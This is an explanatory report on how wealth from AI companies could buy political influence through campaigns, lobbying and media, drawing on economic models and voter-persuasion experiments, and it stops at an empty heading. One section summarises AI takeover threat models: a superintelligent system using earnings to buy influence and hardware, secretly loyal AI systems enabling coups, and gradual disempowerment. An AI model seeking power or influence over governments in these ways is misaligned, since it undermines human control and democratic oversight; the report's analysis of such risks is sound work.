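# How fast AI wealth can buy political influence through campaign spending, lobbying and media ownership

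## AI fortunes and the ways money enters politics

People and companies with large fortunes can gain political influence mainly by paying for election campaigns, lobbying officials, or buying newspapers, broadcasters and online platforms. The growth of artificial intelligence (AI) has created new fortunes in the form of company cash, founders' and employees' shares, and investors' gains. Some of these fortunes are larger than the entire cost of a US election. If a lead in AI keeps producing fortunes this large, how soon could their owners use them to influence governments?

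Political influence here means a change, caused by money, in who wins office, whom officials meet or what governments do. Causation is the hardest part to establish, because donors often back candidates who would have won anyway, and companies often lobby for measures that officials already favour. It also helps to separate the three kinds of change, because money can produce one without the others. A donor can help elect a senator who then votes against the donor's wishes, and a company can get a dozen meetings with officials without changing the bill it lobbied on.

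### The routes and their terms

Most money in American elections moves as contributions or independent expenditures. A contribution is a gift of money to a candidate, a party or a political committee. Federal law caps gifts to candidates, and Mint's *US midterms 2026* gives the limit for an individual in 2025–26 as $3,500 per election. An independent expenditure is spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any candidate, such as an outside group's television advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Texas. Independent expenditures have no cap.

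Its usual vehicle is the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures but may not give to candidates. Outlook India's *US Midterms* puts 2026 campaign spending by the Senate Leadership Fund, a large super PAC that supports Republicans, at $489 million. Super PACs have to name their contributors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden if the contributor is a dark-money group. These are politically active organisations, usually nonprofits, that need not name their donors. Majority Forward, a nonprofit on the Democratic side, is an example. Outlook India reports that OpenSecrets, a research organisation that tracks money in American politics, expected dark money in the 2026 midterms to exceed $1.5 billion, compared with the previous record of $1.35 billion in 2024.

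Lobbying is paid direct contact with officials to change a law, rule or contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, contacted Congress and the White House in the third quarter of 2026 about the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, among other bills, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

Access means meetings and conversations with officials, as distinct from what the officials then decide. AI executives had access to President Trump when they met him at the White House on 29 September 2026. His endorsement of an accord in which six companies promised to regulate themselves, with internal controls and outside audits, was a decision. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the accord coincided with a jump in the companies' lobbying. The timing is weak evidence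 that lobbying secured the meeting, since a president who wanted an agreement on AI would have had to invite the companies that build it, regardless of their spending.

Media ownership influences politics less directly. An owner can appoint editors, change what a newsroom covers or alter how a platform ranks posts, hoping to change how audiences vote or to get officials' attention. Elon Musk's ownership of the social network X is the best-known case among people with AI fortunes.

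### How large the fortunes are

Much of the new wealth sits in two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In October 2026 OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Annualised revenue, or run rate, scales up sales from a recent short period to a full year, so it is partly a forecast. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* gives Anthropic's actual revenue as $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Revenue in the latest quarter was $16.96 billion, which scales to about $68 billion a year, and one analyst estimated that the run rate was already approaching $90 billion.

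Investors put far higher values on the companies themselves. Eadicicco and Duffy's *OpenAI files for IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had lowered the target to $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anthropic first sold shares to the general public in November, in an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share. On 3 December the price reached $122.18, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put the company's market value at roughly $1.63 trillion.

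A large part of that value belongs to a few people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Musk is even richer, and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, drawing on the BBC, called him the first trillionaire in history in *На проміжні вибори у США витратили рекордні 12 мільярдів доларів* (2026). It is hard to say how much of his fortune comes from AI, since it also comes from rockets, satellites and cars. Investors in the companies that supply AI have also gained. The market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion in October 2026, Infobae reports.

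### What politics costs by comparison

OpenSecrets projected that the 2026 midterms would cost $11.9 billion, nearly 30% more than those of 2022. Other totals differ because they count different things. KJZZ's *Democrats — and Elon Musk — continue to dominate midterm campaign fundraising* (2026), using Federal Election Commission data, puts the amount raised since the start of 2025 at more than $15 billion, only half of which had been paid out by mid-October. Fundraising totals can also count the same dollar twice when one committee transfers it to another.

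The *Political Projection Report* (2026) from AdImpact, an advertising tracker, forecast $11.6 billion for advertising alone, close to OpenSecrets' projection of $11.9 billion. More than half of AdImpact's total was for governors' races, state legislatures and other contests below the federal level, whereas the OpenSecrets projection seems to cover federal races only. A 30% rise to $11.9 billion implies a 2022 base of about $9.2 billion, but OpenSecrets counted $16.7 billion for state and federal races together that year, according to Washington Examiner's *Midterm Countdown* (2026).

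Less money goes to federal lobbying. Bloomberg Government put the total at about $5.3 billion for 2025, and The Hilltop (2026) reports that OpenSecrets also found a total above $5 billion, for the first time. Neither figure is exact because some of the money appears twice in the disclosure database, in the client's report and in the lobbying firm's, according to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*.

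The fortunes are very large compared with these sums. The Anthropic founders' holding at the offer price was worth more than twelve times the projected cost of the midterms. Musk, the largest individual donor, gave nearly $500 million, or about 0.05% of a trillion dollars. For a household worth $200,000, the same share would be $100.

AI companies spend very little on lobbying compared with their sales. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million for the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted a combined $7.5 million. The totals differ because Nvidia reports under a tax-law definition of lobbying, while the other two report under the lobbying statute. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending for the first half of the year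 at $3.53 million. Anthropic's nine-month total of about $5.6 million is roughly what it made in sales every 67 minutes over the same period.

### Why revenue is not a political budget

Revenue is what customers pay a company before it covers its costs, and AI companies' costs are enormous. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares, listed about $900.9 billion of contractual commitments, mostly for computing capacity and equipment, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports these figures and notes that some of the contracts carry conditions or rights to terminate. OpenAI expects to burn $85 billion of cash in 2028 even if its sales double that year, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration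 with SEC*.

The companies can still pay for politics on an ordinary scale. Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, so it could increase its lobbying budget tenfold with little effect on its finances. But it raised much of that money to pay for computing, and if it spent billions on elections, it would have to defend the choice to its shareholders, customers and staff. Individuals can decide alone how to spend their own money. Marketplace reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC concerned with AI policy, and later backed out of giving another $25 million because, he said, the PAC had become a distraction at OpenAI. Very large sums for politics are therefore more likely to come from personal holdings and investors' gains than from company accounts.

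### From shares to influence

The lag is the time between a donor committing money and the first measurable political effect. It has up to four parts: turning shares into cash, building an organisation, waiting for a decision point, and the effect itself. A donor who already holds cash skips the first part, and one who gives to an existing group skips most of the second.

How quickly shareholders can turn their shares into cash depends on the kind of share. Nvidia shareholders can sell on any trading day, except for insiders, who face restrictions. Employees of a private company usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy staff shares at a set price. OpenAI was preparing one in June 2026 at $687.69 a share, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO*, and filed confidentially for a public listing the same month. In August its chief financial officer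 told staff to expect the listing in 2027 or sooner, as Dina reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027.

Insiders cannot sell all their shares as soon as a company lists, because they agree to a lock-up, a period during which they may not sell. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 316 million shares are released on the first trading day, about 1.6 billion within 76 days, and more after each set of results. One of the largest releases, of up to 3 billion shares, comes no later than the 180th day after the prospectus, around mid-May 2027. At the offer price, the first 1.6 billion shares would be worth about $133 billion, but that is a maximum, and heavy selling would push the price down.

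Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the IPO and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days.

The seven founders each sold about $280 million of stock in the IPO. Their combined proceeds of $1.96 billion, before tax and fees, came from selling only about 1.3% of their holding. The 40 biggest donors to the US midterms had together given $2.4 billion by 14 October, according to a Brennan Center for Justice count reported in Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk leads US midterm election donations with nearly $500 million*. Founders can therefore have enough cash for political spending on that scale within a day of a listing, if they want to use it that way.

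Shareholders can also borrow against their shares instead of selling them, if the lock-up terms allow it. Lenders will advance only part of the value of a stock as volatile as Anthropic's, which traded at both $73.85 and $122.18 in roughly its first two weeks.

Building an organisation can take weeks or years. In September 2026 Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which passed the same amount to Texas PAC, a group supporting Paxton. The money could move quickly because both committees already existed. By October, Mint had reported both transfers.

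In-house lobbying has grown far more slowly. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its quarterly spending did not pass $2 million until 2026, a level Microsoft has maintained since 2021. This slow growth may reflect the company's priorities more than any practical obstacle, since a newcomer can hire people who already know the officials. TikTok, for example, paid Ballard Partners, a firm with close ties to the Trump White House, nearly $500,000 in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *MAGA-Linked Lobbying Firms Hit Record Profits Under Trump 2.0*.

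How soon the money can buy influence also depends on when there is a decision to influence. Election dates are fixed, and spending is concentrated just before the vote. Political advertising came to $4.01 billion in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US midterms 2026*, more than a third of the projected total for the two-year cycle. Anthropic's shares began trading sixteen days after the midterms of 3 November, too late for anyone to use the proceeds in that campaign. The next federal general election is in November 2028. By then the lock-up will have mostly expired, and OpenAI's shareholders may also be able to sell if the company keeps to its plan.

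Lobbyists do not have to wait for an election. PYMNTS reports that the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, and that rules on releasing new models moved up AI companies' lobbying agenda. It also says AI regulation is advancing through committees, consultations and comment periods. This would give lobbyists many small opportunities for influence each year, compared with one large opportunity every two years for campaign donors.

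Money may influence politics quickly, but its influence can be hard to attribute because a new rule or an election result doesn't show what would have happened without the money. IBTimes UK credits well-connected lobbyists with several favours to companies in 2025. Nvidia and its rival AMD reportedly won permission to keep exporting advanced chips to China, and the drug company Pfizer won relief from tariffs. But the chip makers had agreed to hand over part of their sales revenue, and Pfizer had promised the government cheaper drugs. Each offer might have been enough to win the favour without a lobbyist.

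## What theory predicts about money and influence

If a few million dollars of lobbying could win permission to sell advanced chips abroad, the return would be so high that companies should be spending far more on politics than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this problem in 1972, when he asked why there was so little money in politics. American campaigns then cost about $200 million, while hundreds of billions of dollars in public spending and regulatory costs were at stake.

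The question is now known as Tullock's puzzle. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003) illustrates the reasoning behind it with a firm that could make $100 in monopoly profit if its competitors disappeared. If the firm can force them out by spending $99, it should, because it still gains $1. The same logic applies to a tariff or a subsidy, so spending on political favours should rise until it nearly equals what the favours are worth.

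Campaign contributions are far smaller than the value of the government decisions at stake. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reports that defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government bought $134 billion of goods and services from the industry. The gap was even larger for sugar, where an earlier estimate implied that $192,000 of contributions in 1985 had saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar given. Returns that high should have led every company to contribute, yet 40% of the Fortune 500 did not even have a political action committee (PAC), a committee through which a company or union gives limited sums to candidates. Legal limits do not explain the low giving, since only 4% of PAC contributions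 were at or near the maximum.

Part of the gap comes from counting only campaign money. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–98, ten times what they gave through PACs. But even $3 billion is small next to a federal budget of $2 trillion.

### Giving as a form of participation

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most donors give because they care about a cause, enjoy politics or were asked by a friend, much as they give to charity, and not to buy anything. Individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, too little to expect a private favour in return. Because politicians could raise what they needed from these donors, interest groups had little leverage.

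They reviewed nearly 40 studies of how individual members of Congress voted to find out what the remaining money bought. In about three-quarters of the estimates, PAC contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. They also analyzed how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points in a member's score on a scale of 0 to 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed the score by more than 30. When they looked only at how each member's own score changed over time, the effect of contributions disappeared.

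The review's evidence is more mixed than its headline result suggests. Four studies supply about half of the estimates in its table, and they mostly found no effect. Of the 34 studies with usable counts, 18 found the predicted effect in at least half of their estimates. Most of those 18 looked at only one or two votes, often on a narrow matter such as dairy subsidies. Money may therefore matter more on narrow issues that few voters follow, although journals may also have been more willing to publish a small study if it found an effect. Roll-call votes also come late in the legislative process, so they would not show whether a donor had got a clause removed in committee.

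The argument that small donors dilute the influence of large ones is also much weaker now than it was in 2000. Large individual donors were then a minor part of the system, and PACs spent only $20 million on independent expenditures. By mid-October 2026 the 40 biggest donors to the midterms had given $2.4 billion, about as much, before adjusting for inflation, as all 21 million individual donors gave in 2000.

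The participation theory is still useful for thinking about AI wealth because it predicts that political giving grows roughly in line with income. The 94 top executives in the 2003 study gave about 0.05% of their annual pay to politics. Musk's midterm giving was about the same share of his whole fortune, rather than of his annual pay. If other newly rich AI founders treat politics as executives did in the 1990s, they will give very large sums without trying to win any particular favour, though their money could still change who gets elected.

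### Contributions as a price for policy

Economists who do regard contributions as payments usually start from Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, a model of how governments set tariffs. The government chooses the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

G = C + aW

C is the total contributions from all lobbies. W is the welfare of the whole population, including the lobbies' members, measured in dollars. The number a is the weight that politicians put on a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. Politicians care about W at least partly because voters who are worse off may turn against them.

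Each lobby first tells the government how much it would give for each possible policy. The government then picks the policy with the highest G and collects the money. Suppose a tariff would earn steelmakers $10 million and cost everyone else $11 million, so that W falls by $1 million. If a is 5, the steelmakers have to offer at least $5 million to make up for the loss, and the tariff is worth buying. If a is 50, they would have to offer at least $50 million, which is more than the tariff would earn them.

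The result is the same as if the government gave extra weight to anyone with a lobby. A dollar of gain to an organised group counts as 1 + a, and a dollar to anyone else counts as a. Lobbying therefore doubles a group's weight when a is 1, but adds only 2% when a is 50.

In *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, Goldberg and Maggi (1999) fitted the model to American trade barriers in 1983. The pattern of protection was broadly as predicted, but the government gave welfare many times more weight than contributions, between 50 and 88 times more in their working paper. If that is right, protection was very expensive to buy, which fits the small amounts that companies offered. But it doesn't explain the sugar subsidy, which costs the public far more than the industry gains, so the industry should not have been willing to pay the price.

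A lobby's wealth hardly matters in this model. A company offers what a policy is worth to it, so an AI company with large cash reserves should offer no more for a given rule than a poorer company with the same amount at stake. AI wealth would increase influence only if AI companies also had more to gain or lose from policy, as they probably do, or if their owners cared less about each dollar they spent.

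Public opinion can also raise the price of influence. Espinosa, Galletta and colleagues (2025), in *Sleeping with the enemy?*, used speeches, donations and lobbying records to study members of Congress with ties to foreign governments. When an international event made ties to a country awkward, politicians with strong ties lost campaign contributions from their own areas and were less willing than weakly connected colleagues to praise the country in speeches. A politician close to an unpopular AI company might behave similarly, although voters may well react less strongly to a company than to a foreign state.

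### Lobbying as information or as help

Lobbyists mostly provide documents and advice rather than money, so one group of models treats lobbying as persuasion. The lobbyist knows something the legislator doesn't, such as how voters in the district feel or what a bill would do to local factories, and uses it to change the legislator's mind. Since the lobbyist has a reason to mislead, the legislator must decide how much to believe.

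If the main purpose of lobbying were persuasion, lobbyists would spend most of their time with undecided legislators. Instead, they concentrate on people who already agree with them, as Hall and Deardorff (2006) point out in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. Vote-buying doesn't easily explain this either, because legislators who already agree don't need to be paid. The estimated prices also seem too low for vote-buying. One careful study estimated that farm PACs had won votes on the 1985 farm bill by increasing their contributions by only $180.

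Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying is a subsidy to allies. A legislator who wants to influence a bill has to draft amendments, negotiate and find supporters, but has limited time and staff and cares about several issues at once. A lobbyist who supplies analysis, draft text and news of other members' intentions reduces the work needed to make progress on one of those issues. A senator might have 20 staff hours to divide between an AI bill and a farm bill. If lobbyists match every hour her staff spend on the AI bill, ten hours of staff time produce twenty hours of work. She is then likely to do more on AI, even though her views haven't changed.

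Research groups with no money to give still get meetings because they can offer legislators expertise. AI companies have an advantage here that other rich companies lack, because they employ many of the people who understand the technology legislators are trying to regulate. Their help could affect a bill within weeks if the bill is already moving and a willing ally sits on the right committee.

But once an ally's office has all the analysis it can use, spending more on the subsidy adds little, and a company without allies has nobody to subsidise. That company would have to persuade a sceptic, which Hall and Deardorff consider possible but relatively uncommon, or pay to elect someone friendlier and wait for the next election.

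### Threats that cost nothing

All these models measure influence by the money spent. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, argue that most of the effect may come from money that is never spent. An interest group can promise a candidate a gift for supporting its policy and threaten to fund her opponent if she refuses.

In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger of two candidates and would give $10,000 to her opponent if she withheld her support. By agreeing, she gains $2,000 and avoids $10,000 of hostile spending, so she offers as much support as she would for a plain gift of $12,000. The weaker candidate cooperates too, because refusing would raise the group's gift to his opponent from $2,000 to $10,000, ath​reat worth $8,000. The group therefore gets $20,000 worth of support for $2,000. In a close race it may not need to give anything,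 because the threat alone wins support from both candidates.

A group can also use the same reserve to threaten many candidates at once. In the 1998 elections, 17 sugar PACs gave $1.2 million to House candidates and kept $800,000 in reserve. Chamon and Kaplan calculate that if 11 of these PACs had each threatened to give $10,000 to the opponent of every House winner, the threats would have totalled about $48 million, 40 times what the PACs actually gave. This helps explain how a small industry kept a programme worth $1 billion a year to it.

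Records of House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit several of the model's predictions. Groups that gave to both parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race. Even where the winner took 51% of the vote or less, only 7.4% of their money went to two-sided giving, while standard models predict an even split in such races. These groups also gave more on average to candidates who won easily ($182,000 in 2010 prices) than to those in close contests ($133,000). But a group that only wanted access to likely winners would also give more to them, and would have reason not to annoy them by funding their opponents. The direct evidence of threats is anecdotal. For example, the tobacco industry moved its money towards Republicans in the 1990s after Democrats had supported laws and lawsuits against it.

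The theory also assumes a single interest group. The threat is much weaker if a rival group promises to protect any candidate who is attacked. It would also fail if enough legislators defied it together, since a reserve of $800,000 pays for only 80 gifts of $10,000. The group must also convince candidates that it would carry out the threat, which may require defeating someone first. Many observers interpret the crypto industry's 2024 spending as an effort to do this.

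Among the theories covered so far, this one predicts the most influence for very large fortunes. Independent expenditures have no cap, and Chamon and Kaplan conclude that removing limits on outside spending in 2010 increased interest groups' influence even if it did not increase their spending. A super PAC with $100 million might change how legislators behave as soon as they hear of it, months before an election. Almost none of that money would appear in spending records, so studies based on those records would understate the influence.

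### What a tenfold increase buys

In every kind of political spending, the effect of one side's money depends on how much its rivals spend. Economists often model elections, lawsuits and lobbying battles with Tullock's formula, in which a side that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability x/(x + y). The formula assumes that only money affects the result, so it exaggerates what money can do when voters already have firm views.

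| First side spends | Second side spends | First side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $20 million | $10 million | 67% |
| $50 million | $10 million | 83% |
| $100 million | $10 million | 91% |
| $100 million | $50 million | 67% |
| $100 million | $100 million | 50% |

If the first side raises its spending from $10 million to $100 million and the rival does not respond, the first side's chance of winning rises from 50% to 91%. The first extra $10 million adds 17 percentage points and the last adds less than one. If the rival matches the increase, the first side has spent another $90 million and its chance is still 50%.

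Whether the rival responds depends on how much it values winning. When a win is worth $40 million to each side, both do best by spending $10 million, as in the first row. If the first side then spends $100 million, the rival does best by spending nothing, because each dollar it spent would add at most 40 cents to its expected gain. No one would spend $100 million on a $40 million prize for profit, but a person with a vast fortune might place much less value on each dollar. If the first side behaves as though winning were worth $400 million, it will spend about $33 million and its rival about $3.3 million, which again gives the first side a 91% chance. If winning is worth $400 million to both, each spends $100 million and again has a 50% chance.

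AI fortunes should therefore have the greatest effect where nobody else has much reason to spend. If opponents spend $100,000 lobbying on an obscure technical rule, spending $1 million against them gives a 91% chance of winning. Even an enormous budget may buy little influence over a law that matters equally to several rich companies, unions or parties.

### Wealth and power in writing about AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how the first project to build a machine far more capable than people might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. He lists economic productivity among the abilities that could help it do so, alongside others such as hacking and social manipulation, because the money the machine earned could buy influence, services and computer hardware. How quickly this happens depends on how long the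 machine takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom considers periods from minutes to decades and thinks a single project is most likely to dominate if the change is fast.

His argument about money holds only if officials can be bought, as in Grossman and Helpman's model with a low value of a, and rivals have no time to respond. The second condition does not hold among the leading companies in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic have similar revenues and valuations and each can afford to answer the other's political spending. It might hold if one company's technology suddenly moved far ahead.

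Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), give wealth a smaller role. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. Advanced AI could replace them. They see danger in AI systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, and in a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems. They tie the risk to what AI can do rather than to a date, and they expect a lead in AI to widen quickly once AI automates AI research. Models of lobbying and campaign money don't apply to such a coup, because the plotters would not need anyone's consent. Money would matter earlier, in winning government contracts for a company or keeping inspectors away, and the ordinary limits on buying influence would still apply there.

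*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that nobody plans. Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and military service. If AI takes over more of the work and AI companies supply more of the revenue, governments will have less reason to listen to everyone else. The companies could then use their economic power to shape laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. This could happen gradually, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

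In Grossman and Helpman's model, this is a fall in *a*, the weight the government gives to public welfare. If *a* dropped from 50 to 1, an organised group's advantage over everyone else would rise from 2% to 100% without any increase in its budget. The argument is plausible for taxes and labour, but *a* also depends on votes, and citizens who no longer work can still vote. Politicians who have to win elections would still have a strong reason to care about them, unless AI money also came to determine how people vote.

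## Randomised experiments on voters and lawmakers

Politicians' dependence on votes protects the public only if money cannot easily change how people vote. Researchers have tested whether it can with randomised experiments, in which chance decides who gets a campaign's message. Campaigns normally choose whom to contact, so the people they reach already differ from everyone else. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so any later difference too large to be luck must come from the message.

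Randomised experiments suit small, separate acts such as one advertisement, one visit or one meeting. Researchers cannot randomly assign twenty years of donations to a party. They also cannot easily measure the threat that Chamon and Kaplan describe, because every candidate in the country can read about a super PAC with $100 million, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

### Campaign contact before general elections

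*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) brings together 49 field experiments, which test real campaigns on real voters. Forty were existing studies of mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and nine were new. The existing studies suggested that contact in the last two months before a general election won over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the data.

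Most of the new studies tested doorstep visits by Working America, a national canvassing organisation. It recruited voters to an online survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect the survey with the visit. Its canvassers then gave some of them a political message and others a placebo message, and both groups later answered survey questions about the candidates. The comparison included only people who had opened the door. Kalla and Broockman combined the new results with earlier studies of personal contact and estimated an average effect of 0.58 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.50 to 1.66, so the true effect could be zero.

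Poor canvassing doesn't explain the result, because the same organisation raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016. Opponents also can't have cancelled out the effect with their own messages, because they did not know which voters were in which group. Kalla and Broockman explain the result by arguing that most voters in a general election already have what they need to decide. Voters can see each candidate's party on the ballot, and by the last weeks they have heard the main arguments from the news.

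### Primaries, ballot measures and timing

Voters can't rely on party labels to choose between candidates in a primary or to decide on a ballot measure, so information from a campaign can change their choice. Before the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. This was nearly three times the average effect in other primaries. The estimate was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

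A smaller test in North Carolina compared two races among the same voters. Canvassers left leaflets about the governor's race and a state Supreme Court race. The ballot showed the candidates' parties only for the governor's race. Support rose by the equivalent of about 9 points in the court race and 3.5 points in the governor's race. The larger effect in the court race fits the theory, but the gap between the two estimates could be due to chance.

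The theory also predicts that AI donors' spending in a New York primary in 2026 was more likely to persuade voters than the same spending in a general election. Each vote won also counts for more in a primary, because fewer people vote. But a primary only decides a party's nominee, who in a competitive district must still win in November.

Even in general elections, campaigns can persuade people months before the vote, but the effect doesn't last. Kalla and Broockman found this in the four studies that followed voters over time. The table gives the changes in support in percentage points.

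| Campaign activity | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor's race | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state special election, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. A donor can therefore measurably change opinion within days of paying for a message, which is one of the fastest effects political spending can have. But the change has usually disappeared by election day, and repeating the message closer to the vote doesn't bring it back.

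Working America found a partial way round this in 2016. It used early experiments to find the kinds of voters who responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than ordinary targeting would have. The evidence is weaker than for the other results because they compared changes over time among voters whom the canvassers had chosen rather than assigned at random. Running the experiments also required a large organisation.

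### Advertisements

Kalla and Broockman had only a few studies of television and online advertising. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports a far more thorough test of television-style advertisements, run during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers showed a new sample of Americans one or two current campaign advertisements, or a placebo advertisement for car insurance, and then asked about the candidates. In all, they ran 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people.

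The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Advertisements from super PACs and other outside groups worked no better than the candidates' own.

Coppock and colleagues also found no sign that advertisements worked better in primaries. If anything, general-election advertisements moved ratings slightly more. This does not necessarily contradict Kalla and Broockman, because the two studies measured different things. Coppock and colleagues did not ask how people would vote in the primary, and many of their advertisements concerned Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, about whom most people already had an opinion. An unknown candidate for mayor or Congress has more to gain from being introduced to voters.

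People in a survey have to sit through an advertisement that they could ignore at home. During a real campaign, people also see many advertisements, and the effects might add up. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), dealt with both problems by removing political advertisements. For the last six weeks of the 2020 presidential campaign, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced all political advertisements with commercial ones for a random selection of the users who had agreed to take part. The experiments covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, including those who kept their political advertisements.

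The average Facebook user in the comparison group saw 132 political advertisements in that time. Losing them had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, political knowledge or views of the candidates. The researchers could rule out a change in Trump's favourability of more than 0.024 standard deviations, which is tiny. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from one another.)

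One reason is that Democrats and Republicans mostly saw advertisements from their own party. Of the presidential advertisements, 46% asked for money and 26% tried to persuade. The result therefore shows that the parties' actual advertising achieved little, but a donor who aimed only at undecided voters might do better. The result also comes from a presidential race that almost everyone was already following. Advertising earlier or in a less prominent race might have more effect, although Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found only a small effect on vote share when they randomly assigned precincts to receive Facebook and Instagram advertisements.

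### The price of an extra vote

A very small effect can still be worth buying if advertising is cheap. Allcott and colleagues give the figures needed to calculate what such an effect costs on Facebook.

They estimated that 1,000 showings of a presidential advertisement produced 0.351 net votes for the candidate it supported. A net vote is one vote added to a candidate's lead, so a person who switches from one side to the other counts as two. The average price of 1,000 showings was $25.10. The cost of one net vote is therefore:

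$25.10 ÷ 0.351 = about $72

This price is very uncertain. At the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, 1,000 showings produced about 0.75 net votes, or about $34 per vote. At the other end, the advertisements slightly reduced the candidate's lead, so spending more would not have gained any votes. A narrower definition of presidential advertisements raises the estimate to 0.929 net votes per 1,000 showings, or $27 per vote. For television, Allcott and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Spenkuch and Toniatti of $170 per vote.

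Adding 10,000 votes to a candidate's lead would then cost about $720,000 on Facebook or $1.7 million on television. Someone with an AI fortune could easily afford either sum, and 10,000 votes can decide a close House race.

But the price per vote can't stay constant as spending grows. At $170 each, the $158 million that Musk sent to Texas in September 2026 would have bought about 930,000 net votes, which is hard to believe in a state where most voters already have a party. Facebook advertising produced about 0.02 net votes per user over the six weeks, so a campaign would need to reach 500,000 people, most of the adults in a typical House district, to gain 10,000 votes. To win more votes there, it would have to show the same people more advertisements, and no one knows how quickly that stops working.

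Coppock and colleagues found slight evidence that political advertising loses its effect only slowly as people see more of it. One more advertisement had about the same effect in battleground states, where people see far more advertisements, as it did elsewhere. They caution that their experiments measured the effect of one extra advertisement and cannot show what a whole campaign achieves. Rivals can also respond, and a sudden rush of money a few weeks before an election may raise the price of airtime for everyone.

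### Testing advertisements before running them

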